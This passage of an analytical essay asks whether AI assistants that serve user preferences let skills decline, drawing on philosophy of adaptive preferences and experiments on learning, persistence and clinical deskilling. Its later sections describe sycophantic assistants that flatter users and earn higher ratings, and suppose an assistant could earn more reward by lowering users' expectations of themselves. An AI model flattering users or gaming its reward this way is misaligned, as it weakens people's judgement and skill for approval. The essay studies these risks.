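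According to Russell, a machine that understood how much people value competence might insist that they keep control of their own lives, but "myopic, lazy humans" may disagree with it. He also sees a tragedy of the commons, where individually sensible choices add up to an outcome nobody wants. Years of hard study may seem pointless to any one person if machines already have the knowledge, but if everyone reasons like this, humanity loses its autonomy. Preferences could in principle cover this as well, since people can prefer to live in a society whose members keep learning. But an assistant that serves one user at a time cannot give that user such a society.

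Russell's own remedy makes the defence look weaker. He thinks the solution is probably a cultural movement, not a technical fix, to reshape people's ideals and preferences towards autonomy and ability. He describes this as "human preference engineering on a global scale". It would be unnecessary if people's preferences reliably protected their competence.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell explains why he doubts that they can. He says scientific curiosity isn't innate and took thousands of years of culture to produce. He thinks we reward learning with grades, praise and Nobel prizes mostly because society has needed skilled people. Once machines remove that need, the culture of learning may decay very rapidly unless people take steps to preserve it. He told the interviewer Maciej Chojnowski that a culture in which everyone learns for its own sake is possible, but not necessarily the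 most likely outcome.

If Russell is right about this, people want to be competent partly because they have to be. If an AI system removes that need, people may eventually stop wanting to be competent. Serving their preferences would then no longer require protecting their competence, and everyone might be satisfied with the system.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to challenge utilitarianism. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just society if those wants shrink to fit what is available. Once the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him doesn't lower the count of satisfied wants.

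Elster thought only some changes in what people want are suspect. A fox might stop wanting grapes because he ate some and disliked them, in which case he has learned something. He might also decide to live simply and deliberately train himself not to want them, as the Stoics advised. In the adaptive case, the fox stops wanting grapes without choosing to or even noticing, because wanting what he can't have is uncomfortable. Elster suggested that reversibility can help distinguish these cases. If we lower the vine, the adaptive fox should want grapes again, while the fox who learned that he dislikes them should not.

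Suppose the programmer says at the end of her year that debugging was always the tedious part of the job and she is glad to be rid of it. She may have tried it and found it dull, decided to go into management, or stopped wanting the skill because it had become so hard for her to get. Her ratings of the assistant would be the same in all three cases. Elster's test is also difficult to run on her. Lowering a vine takes a moment, but becoming good at debugging would take her months of practice, which might give her a taste for it that she never had before.

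Her case is also milder than the fox's, since nothing stops her from practising debugging. But now that she has the assistant, debugging code herself takes more effort than the alternative.

Sen and Nussbaum are concerned with far worse situations. Sen argued that people who have long been deprived often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so measuring their satisfaction understates their deprivation. He cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although Sen regarded the widows as a particularly deprived group. He concluded that we should look at what people can do and be, not only at how content they are.

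Nussbaum describes severely undernourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and felt no anger about their situation until they learned from a government programme that it could be different. She uses cases like this to argue for a list of central capabilities that doesn't depend on what people currently want. But she accepts that adapting desires to what is possible is often harmless. Many children wish they could fly like birds, and it does no harm when they stop. To say which adaptations are bad, Nussbaum needs some account of what people ought to be able to do, and her list provides one.

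A well-paid programmer with a helpful tool is in a very different position from these women, but in both cases, if someone's wants decline along with her abilities, her satisfaction won't reveal the loss.

### Khader's warning

A developer who knows about adaptive preferences may be too quick to diagnose them. The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders often misread what deprived people want. A woman may dislike a restrictive custom but still have good reason to follow it, because she would lose her family's support if she refused. If outsiders assume her judgement is damaged, they give themselves an excuse to ignore her.

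Khader therefore uses a narrow definition. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions bad for her flourishing, and she might well change it after thinking it over and living in better conditions. Even then, Khader wants outsiders to treat the judgment that a preference is adaptive in this way as a suspicion to raise with the person, and to work out with her what should change.

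By this definition, the programmer's indifference to debugging is almost certainly not a problem, since plenty of people flourish without being able to debug. Her preference may also be a sensible response to her job. If her manager sets deadlines that only someone with an assistant can meet, she hands over her debugging for lack of time, and the deadlines should change. A user who no longer cared whether she made any plans of her own would be a more serious case. Even then, under Khader's approach, the assistant's developers would begin by asking her about it.

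### Why idealisation doesn't fully solve adaptation

At the end of the year, the programmer could be given all the relevant facts, understand exactly how much skill she has lost, what it might have been worth to her and how she could get it back, and still not want it back. She would have no false belief to correct, so full information wouldn't change her preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that when preferences adapt to someone's surroundings, which may be oppressive or addictive, the new preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the old ones.

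One reply is that the assistant should rely on what she wanted on her first day, before it could influence her. This would have detected the loss, but it would also let her early preferences override every later change of mind, including good ones. If she had discovered during the year that she loved designing software and found fault-finding boring, we would want the assistant to take that seriously. Weighing her past, present and future preferences together doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone then has to choose the weights.

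A more ambitious reply is to idealise further, and ask what she would want if she had lived both lives, one with the skill and one without. The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could judge both lives from a single viewpoint, since living one life changes how a person sees the others. Even if someone could, we would still have to decide which influences distort preferences, because removing every influence would leave no preferences at all. It's hard to explain why losing an ability distorts a preference, while gaining one improves it, without assuming that the ability is worth having. A designer who assumes this has already made capability part of the standard, even if they call it idealised preference.

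A defender could try to avoid this by looking only at how the preference arose, perhaps accepting it if the person would approve of that process. This test works well for preferences produced by deception or pressure. It works less well for those produced by a year of convenient help, which the programmer may fully approve of, partly because she no longer misses the skills she lost.

The defender can also accept the conclusion and say that if the person knows the facts and really doesn't mind, perhaps nothing has gone wrong. For debugging this seems right to me, at least where nobody else depends on her ability to do it. Most people can't ride a horse or sharpen a scythe, and few of them regret it. I find the reply much less convincing for the general capacities to reason and to direct one's own life. To idealise someone's preferences, we start with her actual judgement and ask where further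 thought would take it. If years of help had made her less inclined to think things over, we would have less of her own judgement to start from, and more of the answer would have to come from whoever designed the idealisation.

Informed, properly measured preferences probably cover most particular skills. They cover capability least well where the assistant can change the preferences that are supposed to keep it in check. This change doesn't have to be accidental. Russell observes that a system rewarded for clicks can do better by making its users more predictable than by learning what they like. An assistant rewarded for satisfying users could similarly earn more reward if they came to expect less of themselves.

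### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target. They argue, in part, that the preferences Russell relies on may not exist until somebody asks for them. In their account, people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they face a choice, and some values have no common scale. The programmer may care about both mastering her craft and being home by six, with no settled view on how much of one she would trade for the other. If asked to rank two complete lives, she might be unable to, but this would not mean she was indifferent between them.

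They also argue that common alignment methods already serve something other than preferences. A labeller who marks an answer as helpful or harmless is judging whether it meets a standard, not reporting what she wants for her own life. They propose making such standards explicit and fitting them to each system's social role.

They also suggest what their ideal assistant might be like. It doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that her wishes in one context carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people.

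None of this mentions the user's skills, though some of it would protect them indirectly. If the programmer values being good at her trade, an assistant that gives her values priority over her requests has a reason to offer her a hint before the finished code. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that the assistant should empower people, but they mean empowering them to choose well, and someone can make a well-informed choice to let her skills decline. If the programmer no longer values her skill, their list gives the assistant no clear reason to protect it.

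Whether the standard includes the programmer's development would therefore depend on the assistant's role. We expect a tutor to leave students more able, and would criticise one who did their homework for them. We don't expect this of a secretary, and an executive who forgot how to book a flight couldn't fairly blame the secretary who had always done it. An AI assistant can be both tutor and secretary to the same user, so calling it an "assistant" doesn't settle which expectations apply. The programmer, her employer and the company's customers might also disagree about which ones do.

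Standards of this kind are less vulnerable to adaptation than preferences are. A medical school doesn't lower its requirements because one student has stopped caring about diagnosis, and a standard for assistants wouldn't fall because one user's ambitions had. But it could fall if everyone's ambitions did. Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiating standards may simply endorse whatever bad values people bring to the process. Similarly, a society that had grown used to doing very little for itself might agree on assistants that kept it that way.

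A role-based standard could thus include human development, but only if someone wrote it in, which would be easier while people still had the relevant skills and could say what they were worth. For an assistant that trainees use, the clause could be fairly modest. It might require the assistant to tell a new user which skills she is likely to miss out on, record which of them she wants to acquire, and raise the matter again from time to time. She could still change her mind, but she and the developer could look back at what she had wanted before she started using the assistant.

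## Whether getting what one asks for weakens skill

An assistant can warn new users about the skills they are likely to miss only if its developer knows how long-term use affects people. Nobody has yet given AI assistants to a random half of a group of trainees and followed everyone for years. Instead, researchers have run many short experiments, some under fifteen minutes long, and compared how doctors and call-centre workers performed before and after an AI tool was introduced.

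Some of their results seem to conflict because they concern different harms. A person may lose a skill, fail to form it, or keep it but give up sooner when no help is available. The programmer who couldn't find the fault in her own code might be in any of these positions.

### Failing to learn

The experiment closest to her case also involved programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All coded regularly, but none had used Trio. Everyone had written instructions and web search, and a random half could also ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. After up to 35 minutes of work, they all took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, what a piece of code does,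 and finding errors.

The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 67%. (The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur in about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions. AI did help people finish. All 26 people who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

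The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. The researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this is weaker evidence than the overall score, but it is what one would expect if people learn to debug mainly through practice.

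Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six styles of use.

| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
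| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Each row has so few people that a repeat of the experiment could easily produce different averages. People also chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking about concepts makes anyone learn more. For example, the four who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start. Still, everyone in the table got what they asked for, and some did about as well on the quiz as people without AI, so what people ask for seems to matter a good deal. The four who had the AI write everything finished about three and a half minutes sooner than the average person without AI but scored 28 points lower.

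The experiment's conditions encouraged people to hand the work to the AI. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as possible, and nobody needed the Trio library for their job. A trainee who expected to use a library for years would have more reason to understand it. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which do more of the work with less human involvement than a chat assistant, to reduce learning further. The programmers with AI learned less of a new skill, though none lost an existing skill during the experiment.

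Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs over longer periods. In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues on Stanford's SCALE research team reviewed 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education. In one, Barcaui had 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less simply because they studied for less time, but many people use ChatGPT to spend less time on a task.

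In another paper in the review, Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, a mathematics platform that American schools and colleges use. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which they can't. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the word problems when unsupervised. When they later answered questions under supervision, their odds of getting the word problems right had fallen by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The data can't show which students used ChatGPT, and something else may have changed for word problems at the same time. But the students were doing their own coursework with whatever tools they liked, so the result doesn't depend on an artificial task.

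### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three last problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty. The third experiment used the same design with short texts and multiple-choice questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

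| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't add fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The researchers therefore compared a control group without its weakest members to an AI group that still had most of its own.

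Liu and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and fixed it in Experiment 2 by testing everyone before the AI appeared. They then excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or roughly one more missed problem for every six people. The gap remained among people who had solved all three problems in the first test, but the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The strongest evidence for an effect on persistence therefore comes from the reading experiment, where the AI group skipped significantly more often. However, that experiment was much smaller, and it counted any answer that took less than five seconds as a skip.

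Skipped fraction problems count as unsolved, and they account for about half of the gap in each of the first two experiments. Wrong answers account for the other half. Unaided scores can therefore fall even if people's ability stays the same, because some people no longer try.

At the end of Experiment 2, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and skipped 5%. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89%. These differences don't establish that asking for answers caused the lower scores, because people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may already have been less willing to work. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but it had only three easy problems,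 so it was a poor measure of who would persist with harder ones.

The experiments also can't distinguish harm caused by using AI from the effect of missing practice. By the time the sidebar disappeared, people in the control group had done eleven or twelve fraction problems by hand, while many in the AI group had done very few. A third group that spent those ten minutes on something unrelated would have helped. If its members had done as badly as the AI users, the only harm from the AI would have been a missed warm-up. The difference may not matter much in practice for a beginner, who learns by practicing, but it matters more for someone who already has the skill and could warm up again in ten minutes.

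Participants also had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues told them that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so someone who had just lost free help could reasonably decide that the last three problems weren't worth the effort. A programmer whose customers are waiting is under much more pressure to continue.

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that might reduce persistence, though the experiments measured neither. After seeing a machine finish a task in seconds, people may come to feel that the same task takes too long by hand. If so, the problem could reinforce itself, since each task someone hands over makes the next one feel more tedious. People may also never find out what they could have done alone.

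### Losing a skill already held

We can't learn much about experts from studies of students and online volunteers. The most widely reported evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors perform without the software after they have used it.

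The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

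The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a longer-term trend, a different mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the fall. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But the same pattern would appear if some centres had been lucky in the first three months and then returned to their usual rates.

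Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still be as able to recognise an adenoma as before. Scientific American quotes the authors' suggestion that continuous exposure can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused". A doctor used to AI assistance may look less carefully without it. That would resemble the skipped fraction problems more than a lost skill, and reminding her to concentrate might help more than retraining.

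A more recent trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

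The seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found such a polyp in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last, and so no clear sign that these doctors had learned from the software or become worse without it. The six experienced doctors' rates over the same periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change at any point.

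I don't think the Norwegian trial refutes the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall in detection from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps under five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in spotting the smallest ones. And the software hadn't improved the experienced doctors' detection, so perhaps they had never come to rely on it. However, each doctor served as their own comparison, and the researchers planned from the start to look for lasting effects. Together, the two studies leave open whether experts lose this skill, so they don't support telling experienced professionals that AI will make them worse at their jobs.

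### People who come out ahead

In some workplaces, people seem to have learned from the AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents with an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. Shen and Tamkin report that the tool raised the number of problems the agents solved by 15% on average. When it went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

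The agents were in the same situation as the programmer on her bad afternoon, but the result was the opposite. One possible reason is that a suggested reply is also an example of what to say. An agent sees many suggestions in a day, has to decide whether each one suits the customer, and meets similar problems repeatedly. The programmer's assistant gave her long solutions to varied problems, and she didn't have to read the solutions closely. An employer would reasonably count the faster chats as a gain in unaided skill, though they don't prove that the agents understood their products better.

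*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes the research on other professions as mixed. It cites a study in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI. The result for the lawyers should concern anyone who trains beginners. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good.

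Contractor and Reyes's experiment is the strongest short-term evidence against the claim that ordinary chatbots make people learn less. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any generative AI. Proctors watched everyone in person, and no one could use AI on the tests that followed.

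On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. The first test had only five questions, so the early gain was about a third of a question per student. Contractor and Reyes also report that these students wrote better essays without AI a week later, but Walker and colleagues, whose review covers papers up to June 2026, record no improvement in the essays' overall quality. Contractor and Reyes may have revised their analysis since that review, as their manuscript is dated October 2026, but the test scores seem more reliable than the essay result.

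These students may have gained where Liu and colleagues' participants lost partly because of what they asked for. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the students who used AI as working with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, only 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. The few who had the AI do their essays got better marks for them in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. As in the other experiments, the students chose how to use the AI, so comparing them can't show that the way they used it caused the difference.

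The instructions probably mattered too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, that tests would follow and that their pay depended on how well they did. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of their answers, and Shen and Tamkin asked people to work quickly. A student who expects a test has a reason to ask for an explanation. The programmer lacks that reason, because nobody in her office deliberately tests her without the assistant.

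Another difference is how people use the time AI saves. Both groups of undergraduates spent about the same amount of time on the task, so the students with AI could use any time saved on writing to read and search, and they reported shifting their effort that way. An employee who finishes early usually gets another task. AI could therefore improve learning in a fixed study period but reduce it at work, even if people asked it the same questions in both places.

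Schools can decide how to use the time that AI saves, and some have had good results. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, in which teachers used an AI tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The pupils worked in pairs on objectives set by the teacher and took part in a class discussion. They improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than pupils who had ordinary lessons. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the AI and how much from the way teachers organised the lessons around it.

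### Answers, hints and explanations

If finished answers weaken skill, the obvious remedy is an assistant that gives hints instead. The best-known test of this idea, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), involved about 1,000 high school students in Turkey over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with a textbook, another with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with the same model instructed to give teacher-written hints and not reveal the answer.

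According to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*, students with a plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than the textbook group, and those with a guided tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the guided tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, despite its large lead in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were working.

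Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the tools, so their result isn't biased by people choosing their own style of use. It shows that an assistant's design can affect what people learn, but not which part of the design was responsible, because the guided tutor both withheld answers and drew on teachers' knowledge of where students go wrong.

Later experiments suggest that withholding answers isn't enough. Walker and colleagues report an experiment in which Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some students immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. Those who got the answer immediately did better on the final test, although those who had to wait said they felt more independent and had made more effort.

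This needn't contradict the Turkish result. Cao and colleagues gave students feedback on tasks, so their "immediate answer" didn't replace the students' own attempts, and it came with an explanation. A smaller experiment in the review, by Blasco and Charisi with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, found that a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step improved performance more than one that gave only the solution. Students also engaged more with a chatbot that asked questions than with one that answered directly, but found it less helpful, which is a problem for developers who rely on users' ratings.

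Other attempts to guide people have achieved little. In a trial with 6,997 American pupils aged about 11 to 14, an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations slowed their practice and didn't improve their overall learning. In Germany, adding prompts about learning strategies to a standard chatbot made no significant difference to what 241 pupils learned. Singh and colleagues made 97 graduate students write their own debugging hints before they could see the AI's, but their later test scores were no better than those of students who got help on demand.

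Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, and that neither use works consistently. I think the evidence supports little beyond this. It weakens the case for designing a simple "hint mode", because guiding learners well seems to require knowing the subject and the mistakes they make, and a full answer with a good explanation can teach more than a poor hint. An assistant might do well to let the programmer look for the fault first, then show her the fix and explain how she could have found it, but nobody has tested that design on people like her for long enough to know whether it works.

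### From minutes to years

Contractor and Reyes criticise earlier studies for three reasons other than their length. Many test specially built tutors, so their results are weak evidence about the chatbots people actually use. Some compare AI with another good method, such as human tutoring, so a poor result may mean only that the other method was better. And many let participants decide how long to work, which mixes up how much people learn per hour with how long they work. Barcaui's experiment has this last problem, since the ChatGPT users studied for little more than half as long as the others.

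Another weakness of online experiments is that people told not to use AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of them did, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to use other AI tools, although their flat payment gave nobody a financial reason to cheat. If people in a control group secretly use AI on the final test, they look more skilled than they are, and the harm from AI looks larger.

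All the experiments also remove the AI before testing people, which is the wrong measure for skills that people can safely lose. It isn't ideal even for people who have to catch the AI's mistakes, because working alone and spotting mistakes in AI output aren't quite the same skill. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closest to testing the second skill, because it asked people to read code and find errors.

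The biggest gap in the evidence is on long-term effects. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would last for hours, let alone build up over years. Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour and note that skills normally take months or years to form. Contractor and Reyes tested people again after a week. Walker and colleagues found no evidence so far that AI produces lasting gains in learning, so the hope that AI will make a generation more capable is also speculative.

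A few studies lasted longer, but they don't settle the question. One in Walker and colleagues' review followed 155 American university students for a semester. Early access to an AI tutor improved their homework but had no significant effect on the exams they took without AI. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about two years after joining, but most had done only around 100 colonoscopies with the software by then, and it helped them with one narrow part of their work. None of these studies tested what happens when someone uses AI for most of her writing, planning and problem-solving throughout her working life.

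A small loss in a short experiment doesn't show how large the loss would be after a year. It could grow if people practise less and less, as Liu and colleagues fear, or level off if people learn to ask better questions or discover which skills they miss and practise those. Ferdman's more serious worry, about the general capacities to reason and to direct one's own life, remains almost untested, because solving fewer fraction problems after ten minutes with a chatbot isn't evidence that someone has become worse at planning her life.

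Hardly any of this research measures how quickly people recover, either, and a designer has to know that to decide which skills to protect. If the programmer could learn to find her own faults with two weeks of practice, she might reasonably wait until she needed to, but if it would take another year, she ought to know that before she starts.

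## How training signals and separate choices could add up to a loss

If a programmer knows how fast her skill will fade and still asks an assistant for finished code, the loss is largely her own business. It becomes a matter for alignment if developers train assistants on ratings favouring help that weakens people, or if separate choices add up to a tragedy of the commons, as Russell fears.

### What users reward

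*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

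The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. An assistant might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, give moral verdicts that the user accepts without thinking, or write the user's messages to a partner in full. A small language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for harm. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

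Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The figures for value judgments and actions were lower, but each was above 0.01%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or taken actions that didn't fit their values (0.018%). These last two figures are probably underestimates, because they include only harm that shows up in the same conversation.

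Sharma and colleagues also looked at how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of over 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings can therefore reflect a harm, but only if users notice it before they rate.

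The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. High ratings also don't automatically change an assistant's behaviour, so the researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times, and picked the answers that the reward model scored highest. Picking answers this way barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, whereas picking them by raw thumbs-up ratings would probably have raised it.

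Sharma and colleagues say little about skill. They don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. For example, they consider it harmless to forget how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They also give help with technical tasks their lowest rating, so the programmer's whole year of conversations would probably have been rated harmless. They come closest to Ferdman's worry about planning one's own life when they describe a group of users who relied on Claude for almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. But single conversations can't show whether these users had been more capable before.

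Experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provide better evidence of cause and effect. Participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily, were less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a less flattering assistant. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic assistant more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. "Dependence" in the title refers to this wish to return. Cheng and colleagues didn't show that anyone became less able to handle a conflict alone.

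Both papers support the claim that approval in the moment can favour answers that make people's judgment worse. The claim extends to skill only if users also prefer finished work to help that teaches them. One experiment suggests that they do, because students found a chatbot that asked them questions less helpful than one that simply answered, but the experiment was small.

### When someone else decides how much AI to use

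A worker can also lose skill when nobody makes a mistake and no ratings are involved. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a decision-maker who knows exactly how AI use affects a worker's skill and chooses how much the worker should use AI.

Let S be the worker's skill, measured by her output without AI, and let u be the share of her work that she does with AI, from 0 to 1. Then

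output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The term (1 − u)S is the work she does herself. The AI contributes α whoever is using it, and βS depends on her judgment. The term γu reflects diminishing returns, since people hand over the easiest tasks first. Filling in a standard report has a high α and a low β, because a senior partner gets little more from the AI than a new recruit does. Advice on a client's strategy has a low α and a high β.

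Her skill changes over time according to

change in S = κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

where S̄ is the highest skill she could reach and κ is how fast she learns and forgets. Work without AI moves her towards S̄, while work with AI lets her skill fade. If u stays constant, her skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential.

The decision-maker maximises total output over time, discounting later output at a rate δ. In the simplest case, β equals 1, so the AI helps novices and experts equally. Caosun and Aral illustrate this case with S̄ = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. With these values, adopting AI raises total discounted output if α is above 0.75, but it raises long-run output only if α is above 1.25. If α is between these thresholds, a fully informed decision-maker adopts AI even though the worker will eventually produce less than before.

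The table uses their formulas with α = 1 and a worker who starts at full skill. In the last column, a manager who cares much less about later years makes the decision.

| | No AI | She decides (δ = 0.1) | Her manager decides (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 12.5% | 31% |
| Output at the start | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Skill in the long run | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
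| Total output, at her own discount rate | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.80 |

When the worker decides, she accepts a small permanent loss in return for a larger gain in the early years. Caosun and Aral call this "steady-state loss" and consider it an informed trade-off. When her manager decides, the early gain is larger still, but she ends up worse off by her own standards than she would have been without AI, an outcome called the augmentation trap. The trap can also arise when the worker's skill has value beyond her employer's output, such as better prospects in her next job.

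If we count time in years, her output stays above its original level for about seven years under her own plan and about four under her manager's, so both plans would look successful in a one-year trial.

An assistant that served her informed preferences would choose the middle column, and one that served the preferences of the manager who bought it would choose the last. In this model, an assistant that serves preferences fails to protect her only when it serves someone else's.

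Caosun and Aral's other main result is more worrying for trainees. When the AI's usefulness depends less on the user's expertise, experienced workers can reach their full potential while novices lose all their skill. This happens because less skilled workers gain more by handing work to the AI, and so practise less.

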